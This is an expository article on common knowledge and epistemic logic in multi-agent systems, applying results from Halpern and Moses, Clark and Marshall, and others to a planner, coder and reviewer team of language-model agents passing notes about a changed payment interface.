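# Communication Topology, Observation and Common Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems

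## Agents that see different things, and the levels of group knowledge

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs that work on a task together and pass messages to one another. Each program can act only on the information it receives, and usually none sees everything the others see. Since the late 1960s, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have studied what the members of such a group, human or artificial, can know about the world and about each other. Their central concept is common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This research now also applies to teams of language-model agents.

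For example, three such agents might maintain an online shop's payment code. A planner decides what needs doing, a coder writes the change, and a reviewer checks it before it goes live. The planner reads in a payment library's release notes that the function for charging a customer, which used to need only an amount, now also needs a currency. The coder still has the old documentation, and the reviewer has seen neither the release notes nor the documentation. What happens next depends on who learns of the new requirement and, less obviously, on who knows that the others have learned of it.

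### What an agent holds, and how agents are joined

A language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model requests a file, a web search or a test run, the surrounding software carries out the request, and the result is added to the text the model receives at the next step. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only the text it receives at that step, which is called its context. The context consists of standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, documents, and the history of messages and results. Its length is limited, and when it fills up, many systems have the model summarise the history and continue from the summary. Anthropic warns that too severe a summary can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later, so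 a fact that an agent received earlier may no longer be in its context.

Agents usually have separate contexts, so information in one agent's context reaches another agent only through a channel that a developer has built. The team's wiring graph is a diagram with a dot for each agent and an arrow for each channel.

In a pipeline, each agent passes its work to the next, here from planner to coder to reviewer. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend starting the reviewer in a fresh context with the code change but not the coder's account of it, because a model that has the earlier choices in its context will easily agree with them. In the payment example, however, a reviewer without that account finds an unfamiliar currency in the call and cannot tell whether it is a correct adaptation or a mistake unless it investigates.

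A hub is an agent to which all the others report. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system whose hub is a lead agent that splits a research question into parts, creates subagents to search in parallel, and assembles what they return. A subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and return a summary of one or two thousand. As of June 2025, the subagents could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent could not steer them while they ran. When given a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic blames the vague instruction and responded with fuller task descriptions. But the two subagents could not have noticed the overlap, because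 neither could see what the other was searching for.

Agents can also share information through a common store, such as a file, a database or a message board that all of them read and write. Whether this removes the whole difficulty depends on what each agent knows about what the others have read.

### Four ways for a group to know something

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) start with only two requirements for knowledge: what an agent knows depends on its own history (what it started with and what it has observed since), and only true things can be known. Saying that a program "knows" something in this sense doesn't imply that it has an inner life. The planner has individual knowledge that the interface has changed. The coder doesn't, because everything it has seen is also consistent with the old interface still being in place.

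Suppose the coder sees in the shop's code that every existing call passes an amount and no currency, while the planner has read the release notes but not the code. No agent knows that the shop's payments are about to fail, but anyone with both contexts would see it immediately. Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge. It is the weakest state on their scale, because a group can have distributed knowledge of a fact even if no member knows it.

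The planner then sends separate messages to the coder and the reviewer. If both messages arrive, all three agents know of the change, which makes it mutual knowledge. But the coder doesn't know that the reviewer received a message. It may expect the reviewer to reject the new call as an error, and add an unnecessary fallback to the old form to pass review.

The planner could end each message with a line saying that the other agent has been told too. The coder and the reviewer then each know that the other knows about the change, which makes it level-2 mutual knowledge. But the coder cannot tell whether the reviewer's message included the same line, so it does not know whether the reviewer knows that the coder knows. Another line in each message could settle this, but the same uncertainty would arise one level up, whereas common knowledge leaves no such uncertainty at any level.

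In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), Clark and Marshall use a series of stories about a newspaper to show that the higher levels of group knowledge can make a practical difference. Ann and a friend read in the early edition that the Roxy cinema is showing *A Day at the Races* that night. The late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. The friend notices the correction and circles it in red. Ann later picks up the same copy, reads the correction and recognises her friend's circle, but the friend has no way of knowing that she has seen it. If Ann now asks about the film at the Roxy tonight, the friend will very likely think she means *A Day at the Races*, even though both of them know the right film and Ann knows that her friend knows it. Clark and Marshall then close this gap and construct the next, first with a pencil mark and then with a mirror, and argue that this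 can be repeated indefinitely.

The newspaper in the story is a shared store. Two agents that read the same file at different times are in much the same position as Ann and her friend. A log of who has read the file does not solve the problem, because the agents would then need to know who has read the log. Halpern and Moses describe a case in which all the levels are equivalent. The processors' knowledge there is based on the contents of a shared memory, so whatever one processor knows is common knowledge among all of them. When each processor has its own memory and a network connects them, the levels differ, and each level makes possible some task that the level below does not. A language-model agent that copies a shared file into its own context is like one of these networked processors.

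### The muddy children

The best-known demonstration that these levels matter is a puzzle about children with dirty faces, which was already in circulation when the mathematician J. E. Littlewood printed a version in 1953. In a group of several children, only Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove that they are muddy, and each time the children answer simultaneously. They all reason perfectly and tell the truth.

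The father's remark lets Alice and Bob work out that they are muddy, even though every child already knew that somebody was. Alice could see the mud on Bob, Bob could see the mud on Alice, and the clean children could see both. At the first question everyone answers "no". Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud on anyone else, concluded from the father's remark that he was muddy, and answered "yes". He answered "no", so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, and both answer "yes" to the second question.

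Without the remark, this reasoning fails. If Alice were clean, Bob would still see no mud, but he would have no reason to think there was any, so he would answer "no". He would also answer "no" if she were muddy, so Alice learns nothing from his answer. The father would hear the same answer however many times he repeated the question.

What the children lacked at the start was the second level. Alice knew that somebody was muddy. She did not know that Bob knew it, because for all she could tell her own forehead was clean and Bob was looking at no mud at all. The public remark gave her that knowledge. With more muddy children the missing level is higher: if there are ten, the fact is mutual knowledge up to level 9 before the father speaks, and the muddy children need level 10. What he in fact gives them, as Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, stress, is common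 knowledge, which is more than the puzzle requires. (Other tasks are stricter; in the coordinated attack problem, where two generals must strike together or not at all, no finite level is enough.)

Halpern and Moses point out that the father would not have helped the children if he had taken each one aside and said the same words privately, without the others noticing. So in the payment team, an announcement that all three agents see one another receive adds information even after the planner has written to each of them separately.

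The puzzle also depends on the father's honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* point out that, in a version with diners who have barbecue sauce on their faces, the cook's announcement must be truthful to produce common knowledge rather than common belief.

### Where the idea comes from

David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if each knows what behaviour to expect from the others. David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, concluding that a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention only if its members have common knowledge of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the sociologist Morris Friedell had already given a mathematical analysis in a 1967 technical report, though Lewis usually gets the credit. Robert Aumann gave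 his own definition in 1976, in terms of sets of possible states of the world, and economists took it up. Halpern and Moses introduced the concept to distributed computing in a 1984 conference paper, published in journal form in 1990. Stephen Schiffer (1972), followed by Clark and Marshall, used "mutual knowledge" for what Lewis called common knowledge, but most later authors use it to mean only that everyone knows something, whether or not they know that the others know it. Lewis himself came to regret the term "common knowledge", because what a group takes for granted in this way may not be knowledge, or even true, as would happen if a whole team of agents were given instructions containing the same wrong line.

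### Two sources of common knowledge

If common knowledge consists of infinitely many statements about who knows what, people cannot acquire it by working through them all. Clark and Marshall remark that a grasp of anything beyond the fourth level is easily lost. Adapting Lewis, they argue that people look for a suitable basis instead. A state of affairs is a suitable basis if everyone has reason to believe that it holds, if it indicates to everyone that the others have reason to believe this too, and if it indicates the fact in question. People could derive as many levels as they liked from such a basis, so they don't have to work through them. The two main kinds of basis are membership of a community and joint presence at an event.

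Licensed drivers have common knowledge of what a red traffic light means because they belong to the community of licensed drivers. This assumes that everyone in the community knows the fact, and that the people concerned have common knowledge that they belong to it. The nearest equivalent for software agents is a set of instructions that all of them receive before they start. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with the contents of files named CLAUDE.md in its context, and a developer could write the new form of the payment call into such a file. That alone would give each agent individual knowledge. For common knowledge, the agents must also know that the others start from the same file, and the simplest way to arrange this is to write in the file that every agent on the team receives it. This resembles a definition by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, quoted by Clark and Marshall,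 in which the people concerned know the fact and also know this very statement. Instructions cover only what the developer knew beforehand, so they would not include what the planner found out about the interface in the middle of the job.

For news of that sort, the group needs the other source, joint presence. In Clark and Marshall's example, two people sit across a table with a lighted candle between them, and each sees the candle and sees the other looking at it. They have to assume that they are looking at the same time, that both are paying attention, and that each can draw the same conclusions as the other. Weaker evidence requires more assumptions. If someone only mentions a candle, they must also assume that the hearer understands the words, and if the shared moment is in the past, that both can recall it.

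The software counterpart is a public broadcast, which sends one message to the planner, the coder and the reviewer on a channel where each can see that the others receive it. The assumptions that hold automatically at a table are harder to meet in software. Messages may arrive at different moments or fail to arrive. An agent with a long context may overlook the message, since Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows. A later summary may also drop it. Each agent must also work out from the list of recipients what the others now know, and count on them to do the same. Halpern and Moses, writing about ordinary processors, cautioned that it is far from obvious how to imitate joint presence by passing messages.

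Two questions follow for any team of agents. Does the communication topology alone determine what an agent observes, or does that depend just as much on what the other agents send and what summaries leave out? And when does common knowledge fail to arise even though every agent knows the fact and has a channel to the others?

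## From a wiring graph to what each agent knows

Working out what agents know from a wiring graph takes three steps. The first is to find what reaches each agent, the second is to find which situations would look the same to it, and the third is to check what is true in all of those situations. Halpern and Moses worked out the second and third steps for networks of processors. A recent preprint adds the first step for teams of language-model agents.

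### What an agent observes

The global state of a system is a full description of it at one moment, including what every agent holds and which messages have arrived. Each agent sees only part of it. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, defines that part by the agent's incoming wires. (The preprint compares agent software with networks of genes, but the definition doesn't depend on the comparison.) If agent i has n incoming wires, its observation in state s is the list

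obsᵢ(s) = (f₁(v₁), f₂(v₂), …, fₙ(vₙ)),

where v₁ to vₙ are the values on those wires in state s, and f₁ to fₙ are the filters that the values pass through. The rule obsᵢ, which gives the agent's observation for every global state, is its observation function.

In Banu's framework, filters are called "optics". Some leave the content unchanged. Others deliver only certain types of data, apply the same operation to every item in a list, or make delivery depend on cost. A wire can apply several filters in sequence. In the payment team, the wire into the reviewer might admit code and block plain text, or shorten every test report to one line.

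Read literally, the definition has two gaps. The first is that the planner at the head of the pipeline has no incoming wires, so by the formula it observes nothing and could never know what it has read in the release notes. Halpern and Moses avoid this problem by including an agent's initial state and the messages it has sent in its history, along with the messages it has received. The second gap is that Banu's formula uses the value at the sending end of each wire, so a note lost on the way would still count as seen. Both gaps close if the observation also includes the agent's initial state and the messages it has sent, and uses the values at the receiving end of each wire.

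Observations also differ in how much of the past they include. Halpern and Moses allow an agent's "view" to be its complete history or only its current state. An agent whose view is its complete history never forgets. If its view is only its current state, it can't distinguish between two pasts that lead to the same state, and it loses whatever it once knew about the difference. The same is true of a language-model agent that continues from a summary.

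Knowing which agents have been in contact is not enough to work out an agent's view. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) models agents that call each other in pairs and, in each call, exchange everything they have learned so far. An agent's view lists its own calls and what it held after each one, but not the calls between other agents. The planner may therefore learn more by calling the reviewer after the reviewer has talked to the coder than by calling before, even though the planner's own list of calls is the same in both cases.

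### A note that may get lost

Suppose the planner, the coder and the reviewer work in a pipeline, and let p be the claim that the charge function now needs a currency. If p is true, the planner sends a note about it to the coder, who passes it on to the reviewer. If p is false, the planner sends nothing. The note may get lost on either hop. Once any note sent has either arrived or been lost, the system is in one of four states.

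| State | What has happened | Planner observes | Coder observes | Reviewer observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p is false, and there is no note | no change | no note | no note |
| 1 | p is true, and the note got lost before the coder | the change | no note | no note |
| 2 | p is true, and the note got lost before the reviewer | the change | the note | no note |
| 3 | p is true, and both received the note | the change | the note | the note |

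Two global states are indistinguishable to an agent if it observes the same thing in both. This relation divides the states into cells of states that the agent cannot tell apart. The planner knows whether it sent a note but not how far the note got, so its cells are {0} and {1, 2, 3}. The coder's are {0, 1} and {2, 3}, and the reviewer's are {0, 1, 2} and {3}.

An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the agent's current cell. Logicians write Kᵢφ for "agent i knows φ". In state 3, the planner's cell is {1, 2, 3}, the coder's is {2, 3} and the reviewer's is {3}. Since p is true in states 1, 2 and 3, all three agents know p.

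Halpern and Moses point out that, under this definition, a processor knows everything that follows from its view, even if it is unaware of it and would need to do a lot of computing to find it out. A language model may have the note in its context and still fail to draw the conclusion. K is best read as an upper limit on what an agent can use, so negative results hold however well the agent reasons. If an agent's complete history does not rule out state 0, the agent cannot rule it out.

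The three kinds of group knowledge are defined using K. Mutual knowledge, Eφ, means that Kᵢφ holds for every agent i in the group. E²φ means that Eφ is itself mutual knowledge, E³φ means that E²φ is, and so on. Common knowledge, Cφ, means that all of these levels hold. Distributed knowledge, Dφ, means that φ holds in every state that the agents' current cells all share.

State 2 gives an example of distributed knowledge. The note got lost between the coder and the reviewer, and no agent knows this. The planner cannot tell how far the note got, the coder cannot tell whether it reached the reviewer, and the reviewer cannot tell whether there ever was a note. But 2 is the only state in all three sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3} and {0, 1, 2}, so anyone with all three observations would know where the note got lost.

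Agents that pool their observations afterwards can still know less than a single observer who watched them all from the start. *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security* (Chong and van der Meyden, 2014) gives the example of two agents that each act once and observe nothing else. They cannot work out who acted first by comparing notes later, so the order of the actions is not distributed knowledge, though a single observer of both would know it. The difference disappears when the agents run in step with a common clock. A hub that collects its workers' transcripts at the end, without timestamps, may therefore know less than one agent would have known after doing all the work itself.

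In the lossy pipeline, p is mutual knowledge only in state 3, because in every other state the reviewer has no note and cannot rule out state 0. Even in state 3, not everyone knows that everyone knows p. The reviewer does, because it has the note and so knows that the system is in state 3. But the coder cannot rule out state 2, in which the reviewer never got the note, and the planner cannot rule out state 1 or 2. In state 3, each agent knows that the agents before it in the pipeline know p, but not whether the agents after it do.

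### Common knowledge as reachability

Halpern and Moses describe a test for common knowledge that covers all the levels at once. It uses the indistinguishability graph, which has a dot for every global state, unlike the wiring graph, whose dots are agents. A line labelled with an agent's name joins two states if that agent cannot tell them apart.

By definition, everyone knows φ in a given state if φ is true there and in every state one line away. Everyone knows that everyone knows φ if Eφ is true in all of those states, so φ must be true in every state up to two lines away. Each further level extends the requirement by one line. So φ is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every state reachable through a chain of lines labelled with any members of the group. For the group of all agents, these states are the connected part of the graph that contains the actual state.

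In the pipeline, a line labelled "coder" joins state 3 to state 2, and a line labelled "reviewer" joins state 2 to state 0, where p is false. When the system is in state 3, no agent considers state 0 possible, but the coder considers state 2 possible, and in state 2 the reviewer would consider state 0 possible. The coder therefore does not know that the reviewer knows p, so mutual knowledge of p fails at the second level and p is not common knowledge. A line labelled "planner" joins state 1 to state 2, so all four states are connected.

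The only facts that are common knowledge in this pipeline are therefore those that hold in all four states, such as the planner's rule of sending a note whenever p is true. Halpern and Moses observe that any fact that holds throughout the system is common knowledge, even if each agent sees the same thing in every state.

The test also clarifies Harman's self-referring definition, in which people know a fact and know this very statement. If φ is true throughout a connected part of the graph, then "φ is common knowledge" is also true throughout it, so everyone there knows both. Economists get the same result using the meet, which is the finest division of the states that never cuts through any agent's cell. *The probability of nontrivial common knowledge* (Collevecchio and LiCalzi, 2012) shows that drawing each agent's lines separately and overlaying the drawings gives the meet.

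The wiring graph influences common knowledge only by affecting which states the agents can tell apart, and the graph itself doesn't appear in this test.

### Acknowledgements and certain delivery

A natural fix is to have the reviewer confirm receipt to the planner over a new wire. Suppose this wire can also lose messages. State 3 now means that the coder and the reviewer both have the note but the acknowledgement was lost. In a new state 4, the acknowledgement arrives. The planner's cells become {0}, {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The coder's are {0, 1} and {2, 3, 4}, and the reviewer's are {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4}.

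In state 4 the planner and the reviewer both know that everyone knows p. The coder still doesn't, because it did not receive the acknowledgement and so cannot rule out state 2, in which the reviewer never got the note. The chain from state 4 through state 2 to state 0 is again two lines long, so the group of three has the same level of mutual knowledge as before.

The planner and the reviewer, taken as a pair, did gain something. Previously the planner had no way of knowing that the reviewer knew p, and now each of the two knows that the other knows it. One level higher they are stuck, because the reviewer cannot tell whether its acknowledgement arrived. This fits a remark by Halpern and Moses about two generals who communicate by messenger: each message that gets through adds at most one level. (They also prove a general theorem that rules out reaching common knowledge in this way, however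 many messages arrive, as long as any message might not.)

If we drop the acknowledgement and make delivery certain, and all three agents know it is certain, states 1 and 2 disappear. Every agent can tell state 0 from state 3, so no line joins them, and p is common knowledge in state 3.

The pipeline still has the same two wires carrying the same note. The planner knows that the reviewer has the note because delivery was guaranteed. In state 0, the coder and the reviewer can tell from the absence of a note that the interface has not changed, and this is also common knowledge. All of this assumes that the agents know when delivery is complete. If an agent might look before the note arrives, there are more states to consider.

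Very reliable delivery does not have the same effect. Suppose each hop loses one note in a hundred, independently of the other. After sending the note, the planner can be 98 per cent sure that the reviewer will get it, and a coder that has passed it on can be 99 per cent sure. But states 1 and 2 are still possible, so the cells are the same as before and p is not common knowledge. Nasiri and colleagues prove a general version of this result for individual and nested knowledge. They define knowledge as probability one, give every possible history a weight above zero, and show that changing the weights can change what an agent knows only if it rules out a history by reducing its weight to zero.

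The lossy pipeline and the reliable one have the same topology, but p becomes common knowledge in only one of them. This contradicts Banu's claim that a system's topology directly determines which kinds of group knowledge it can achieve.

### Four things that decide what an agent can know

The wires, the filters on them and the senders' rules for what to send determine what an agent observes in each state. The set of states the agents consider possible determines what they can conclude from their observations. Changing any of these four can create or destroy knowledge.

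Chong and van der Meyden, who study how to keep secrets inside computer systems, calculate the most that each component of a system may learn under a given graph of permitted information flows. When a component acts, each component it has an arrow to gains a record of the action and everything the acting component was permitted to know just before. The others gain nothing. A system complies with the graph if each component observes the same things in any two runs that permit it the same information. A component may well observe less than the graph permits. For the simplest case, a graph with a single arrow from L to H, they prove that in every system that complies with the graph, L can never know any fact that depends on what H has done.

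Without an acknowledgement wire, the planner is in the same position as L, yet it knows that the reviewer has the note if delivery is guaranteed. The two results are compatible because Chong and van der Meyden assume that any component can take any action at any time. If the coder is certain to pass the note on, its arrival no longer depends on the coder's choices, so the planner can infer it without hearing from anyone.

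A filter on a wire can prevent an agent from learning what the wire would otherwise convey. If delivery is still certain but the wire into the reviewer admits only code, the reviewer observes the same thing in states 0 and 3 and so does not know p, although the planner and the coder still have common knowledge of it between themselves. A filter that summarises can leave the reviewer with partial knowledge. If the reviewer receives only the line "the payment interface has changed", it knows that something is different but cannot distinguish a new currency requirement from, say, a new tax code. Chong and van der Meyden also put filters on the arrows of their graphs. They point out that the infrastructure can enforce some of these filters, but in general the system's designers have to trust the sending component to apply them correctly.

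A message's meaning depends on the rule its sender follows. The note informs the coder of p only because the planner would not have sent it otherwise. If the planner sent the same reminder to check the documentation on every job, the coder would learn nothing about p from it. The coder's own rule matters just as much. Suppose delivery is certain but the coder may choose not to forward the note, and let state 2 now be the state in which it doesn't. The planner cannot tell state 2 from state 3, and the reviewer cannot tell state 2 from state 0. This links all three remaining states, so p is not common knowledge even in state 3, where everyone knows it. A team is in this situation if its coder is a language model that uses its own judgement about which notes to forward, even if the network never loses a message.

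The set of possible states includes every state the agents cannot rule out, even those that never occur. If the network never loses a note but the agents do not know this, states 1 and 2 still belong in the graph, and p is not common knowledge, just as it is not over a lossy network.

The agents may also be unsure about the wiring itself. Apt, Witzel and Zvesper (2009), in *Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures*, study players who send true facts to groups they belong to. Their central example also applies to a payment team whose only channel reaches all three agents and whose planner has sent nothing. If everyone knows that there is no other channel, the coder knows that the reviewer has not learned p, because any message to the reviewer would have reached the coder too. The reviewer's ignorance of p is even common knowledge, although no one has sent a message. If the agents know only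 the channels they belong to, the coder has to allow for a private message from the planner to the reviewer. In this model, not knowing the wiring has the same effect as knowing that every possible group has a channel.

Apt and colleagues also show that this matters only for statements that involve a negation, such as "the reviewer does not know p". Whether the players have common knowledge of p itself is the same in both cases. Publishing the wiring diagram to a team of agents would therefore mainly help them work out who has not heard something. A coder that knows the reviewer hasn't heard of the currency requirement has a reason to explain it.

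### How often a group has any common knowledge

Collevecchio and LiCalzi study common knowledge when each agent's information is random. In their model there are n states, and each agent receives a random division of the states into cells, drawn independently of the other agents'. They calculate the probability that the group has common knowledge of at least one non-trivial fact, meaning a fact that doesn't hold in every state.

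With three states there are five ways to divide them into cells, and so 25 combinations for two agents. In ten of these, some non-trivial fact is common knowledge. If all 25 are equally likely, the probability of non-trivial common knowledge is 0.4. This probability approaches zero as the number of states grows.

In a richer version of the model, an agent has at most m cells, and each state lands in one of them at random. The ratio m/n measures the agent's power of discrimination. More cells for any one agent never lower the probability of common knowledge and can raise it. In simulations with two agents that have as many available cells as there are states, the probability was 0.67 with four states and 0.996 with sixteen. When the number of cells was only the square root of the number of states, it fell from 0.11 to 0.008. (Four states and at most two cells per agent are also the dimensions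 of the lossy pipeline.)

For very large numbers of states, the probability jumps from zero to one as m/n increases. Collevecchio and LiCalzi prove that it approaches one if m/n times the natural logarithm of n stays above the number of agents, and zero if that product stays below 1/8. The critical ratio is therefore around 1/ln n, but the theorems don't cover the range between the two bounds. For two agents and a million states, the first condition means fewer than about seven states per available cell, and the second means more than about 110.

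The reachability test explains the jump. When the cells are small enough, there is very likely a state that every agent can tell apart from all the others. No line leads out of such a state, so everything true in that state is common knowledge. When the cells are large, different agents' cells overlap so much that their lines almost certainly connect all the states.

Collevecchio and LiCalzi offer the result as a benchmark, and it cannot predict how a particular team will do. It concerns common knowledge of any non-trivial fact, which may have nothing to do with the task. It also assumes that the agents' divisions are independent, whereas in a real team they depend heavily on each other, since the reviewer can receive the note only after the coder has. Collevecchio and LiCalzi leave the dependent case to further research.

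## What the shape of the graph settles

As the payment pipeline showed, a wiring graph alone cannot determine what the agents know. It may still determine which statements about knowledge hold whatever rules the agents follow. Logicians have proved theorems of this kind for lines of agents, networks with several paths, and groups that share a channel. Each theorem rests on assumptions about how agents behave, and teams of language models meet only some of them.

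### Lines of agents

*Epistemic Logic for Communication Chains* (Kane and Naumov, 2013) starts from the children's game of telephone. P picks a four-letter word, a, and whispers it to Q. Q changes at most one letter and passes the result, b, to R, who again changes at most one letter and passes the result, c, to S. One possible run is byte, bite, cite.

Kane and Naumov attach knowledge to messages rather than people. The observer of a message is anyone who knows the rules and sees only that message. In this run the observer of a knows that c is not "book", because two people have changed at most one letter each and "book" differs from "byte" in three. The observer of a also knows that the observer of b knows this, because any possible b is at most one letter away from "byte" and so at least two away from "book". If P had picked "toon", the observer of a could not have ruled out "book", since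 "toon", "boon", "book" is a legal run.

No wire leads back to P, yet P learns something about a message that R sends two steps later, because Q and R must follow the one-letter rule.

Under a different rule, the observer of message a would know different things. Kane and Naumov looked for the statements that hold on every run under every rule, and they found that the line adds two axioms. One is the Gateway axiom: if the observer of a knows a fact about a message c further along the line, then the observer of any message b between a and c knows it too. The fact can be about the content of c or about what the observer of c knows, and the axiom works in both directions along the line.

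The proof splices two runs together. Suppose that in the actual run the observer of a knows some fact about c. The observer of b cannot rule out any run with the same b, so let the alternative be any such run. Joining the actual run up to b with the alternative from b onward gives a legal run, because Q's rule relates only a to b, R's rule relates only b to c, and each of these pairs comes from a single legal run. The spliced run has the actual a, and the observer of a knows the fact, so the fact is true in the spliced run. That run also has the alternative's c, and the fact concerns only c, so the fact is true in the alternative too. Since the alternative could be any run with the same b, the observer of b knows the fact.

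In the game, the actual run might be byte, bite, cite and the alternative kite, bite, bits. Splicing them gives byte, bite, bits. Anyone who has seen "byte" can be sure that the spliced run does not end in "book". The alternative ends in the same word as the spliced run, so it does not end in "book" either.

The Disjunction axiom says that if an observer in the middle knows that either a fact about earlier messages or a fact about later messages is true, then the observer knows at least one of the two facts. If the observer of b knew neither, there would be a run with the same b in which the first fact is false, and another in which the second is false. Joining the beginning of the first run to the end of the second gives a run with the same b in which both facts are false, so the observer could not have known that at least one was true.

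The payment pipeline has the same form if the messages are the planner's plan, the coder's change and the reviewer's verdict. Someone who sees only the change cannot know that either the plan was wrong or the verdict will be negative, unless they know which. The verdict can never reveal more about the plan than the change does. Kane and Naumov note that a chain can also represent a timeline, where each "message" is the complete state of the world at one moment. Similarly, when an agent repeatedly summarises its own history, each summary is a message to its later self, and the latest one can't contain more about the start of the job than the one before it, unless the agent goes back to a source.

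That exception points to the main assumption, which is that each agent's rule may connect only the message it receives and the message it sends. Suppose the planner and the reviewer both read the customer's support ticket, but the coder does not. The plan cites the ticket number, the change omits it, and the verdict cites it again. Someone who has seen the plan knows a detail of the verdict that nobody could get from the change. Gateway fails because the ticket is a channel that the diagram left out. A shared repository or web page can also be such a channel. Instructions that never vary don't cause this problem, because they are part of the rules that every observer knows.

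Kane and Naumov also prove that their axioms are complete, meaning that any statement that does not follow from them is false in some run under some set of rules. For a line of agents, the statements that follow from the axioms are therefore exactly those that the shape guarantees, whatever the rules.

### More than one path

When a graph has several paths, a fact may get from one end to the other without any single message in between revealing it. Naumov and Tao (2016) show this in *Knowledge in Communication Networks* with a one-time pad, which encrypts a message using a random key only once. An agent sends its neighbour the message 01001. The neighbour draws the random key 10000 and combines it with the message bit by bit, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ, which gives the ciphertext 11001. The neighbour then sends the key and the ciphertext to a third agent over separate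 channels. The third agent combines them the same way, recovers 01001 and passes it to a fourth.

Anyone who sees the first message knows the last one. But someone who sees only the key or only the ciphertext learns nothing about the last message, because each is compatible with every possible message. The single-channel version of Gateway would be false here. Kane and Naumov foresaw this problem and proposed considering channels jointly. If every path from the observer to the target crosses at least one channel in a set, then anyone who sees all the channels in that set knows at least as much about the target as the observer does.

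A team of agents can split information like this without intending to hide it. If a hub gives one subagent a table of figures and another the column headings, a developer who reads the two transcripts separately will not learn what the figures mean, even though the agent that combines them will know.

Kane and Naumov proved the joint version correct but left open whether it gave a complete logic for networks. Naumov and Tao found a complete logic for every connected graph, in a language where each observer sees a single channel. Their Gateway axiom applies wherever one channel separates the observer from the target, and it takes account of facts on the observer's own side. Let φ be such a fact and ψ a fact about the far side. If φ is true and the observer knows that φ implies ψ, then anyone who sees the separating channel knows ψ. Splicing proves this too, by joining the near side of the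 actual run, where φ is true, to the far side of any run with the same value on the separating channel. The Disjunction axiom then follows and no longer has to be assumed.

The graph still does not determine exactly what an observer knows. In a second version of the protocol, the agent that encrypts and the agent that decrypts may each get one bit wrong. The graph is the same, but an observer who sees 01001 on the first channel no longer knows the last message. They can rule out 01110, which differs in three bits, but not 11101, which differs in two.

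Naumov and Tao suggest using the logic to design protocols for a given network. The designer lists who must be able to learn what, and who must not. If the list contradicts the axioms, no protocol on that network can satisfy it. Otherwise, their completeness proof constructs one that does. The graph therefore determines which combinations of knowledge are possible, but language models that choose their own messages might not send the ones needed to produce a given combination.

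### Messages to a whole group

An arrow in a wiring graph joins two agents, so a chat room that three agents read looks much like three private lines. Apt, Witzel and Zvesper distinguish the two by modelling the wiring as a hypergraph, which is a list of groups of agents. Every member of a group hears a message to that group at the same moment. Each agent starts with some private facts and may send any true fact of its own to any group it belongs to, or stay silent. A state consists of the true facts and the messages sent, without their order. An agent cannot distinguish two states if its own facts and the messages it received are the same in both.

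Common knowledge of someone's ignorance can exist before anyone has sent a message, as in the payment team with a single shared channel. But Apt and colleagues prove that a statement without negation can be common knowledge among two or more players only if someone has sent a message about one of the facts in it to a group that includes them all.

The reachability test shows why. Suppose the planner has told the coder and the reviewer p in separate private messages. The coder did not hear the message to the reviewer, so it cannot rule out a state in which the planner never sent it. In that state the reviewer has heard nothing, so it cannot rule out a third state in which p is false and no messages were sent. Two steps lead from the actual state to one where p is false, so p is not common knowledge. More messages make the chain longer, but as long as none reached the whole group, for each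 one some agent would not have noticed its absence, so the messages can still be removed one by one.

Adding private channels does not make p common knowledge, even if ten agents have one between every pair (45 in all) and mention p on each. A single message stating p on a channel shared by all ten would be enough. The usual wiring diagram, made of arrows, shows both arrangements as a clique, a set of nodes in which every pair is joined. It therefore omits whether the channels are private or shared, which determines in this model whether p becomes common knowledge.

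In Apt and colleagues' model, players can always stay silent, so a state with one message fewer is always possible. The planner and coder in the reliable pipeline had to pass the note on, so the pipeline is not a counterexample to the theorem, even though no message there went to all three agents. Language-model agents usually have some discretion over what they send, so the theorem is a better guide to their behavior than the pipeline is.

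The theorem also assumes that messages are true and that the whole group hears each one at once. Apt and colleagues note that when delivery times are not guaranteed and the players do not reason about time, a message to a group has the same effect on knowledge as a separate message to each member. Posting to a message board that each agent reads whenever it next runs is therefore closer to messaging each agent privately than to telling the whole group at once.

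### Passing on what others have said

So far, the players have sent only facts they had from the start, but in a payment team the coder must also be able to relay what the planner found out. Apt and colleagues extend the model to let players forward facts, provided that every message can be traced back, without going in a circle, to a player who had the fact at the start. Common knowledge of a statement without negation still requires a message to the whole group, but many of the other results change.

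Suppose the planner has a channel to the coder, the coder has a channel to the reviewer, and the planner tells the coder p. If the coder cannot forward p, the planner knows that the reviewer has not learned it. If the coder can forward p, the planner does not know this, even if the coder says nothing. A developer who wants to be sure that the reviewer judges without the planner's reasoning must therefore prevent the coder from relaying it, in addition to leaving out a direct channel between planner and reviewer.

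Forwarding also makes a published wiring diagram more useful. When players could send only their own facts, the diagram mattered only for statements with a negation. Suppose a tester now sits between the coder and the reviewer, and p travels from planner to coder to tester to reviewer. A reviewer that knows the wiring knows that the tester can only have heard p from the coder, so the coder must know p. Without the diagram, the reviewer must allow for the planner having told the tester directly. "The reviewer knows that the coder knows p" therefore depends on whether the agents know the graph, even though it contains no negation. Apt and colleagues prove that, with forwarding, the earlier result holds only for statements in which knowledge is not nested.

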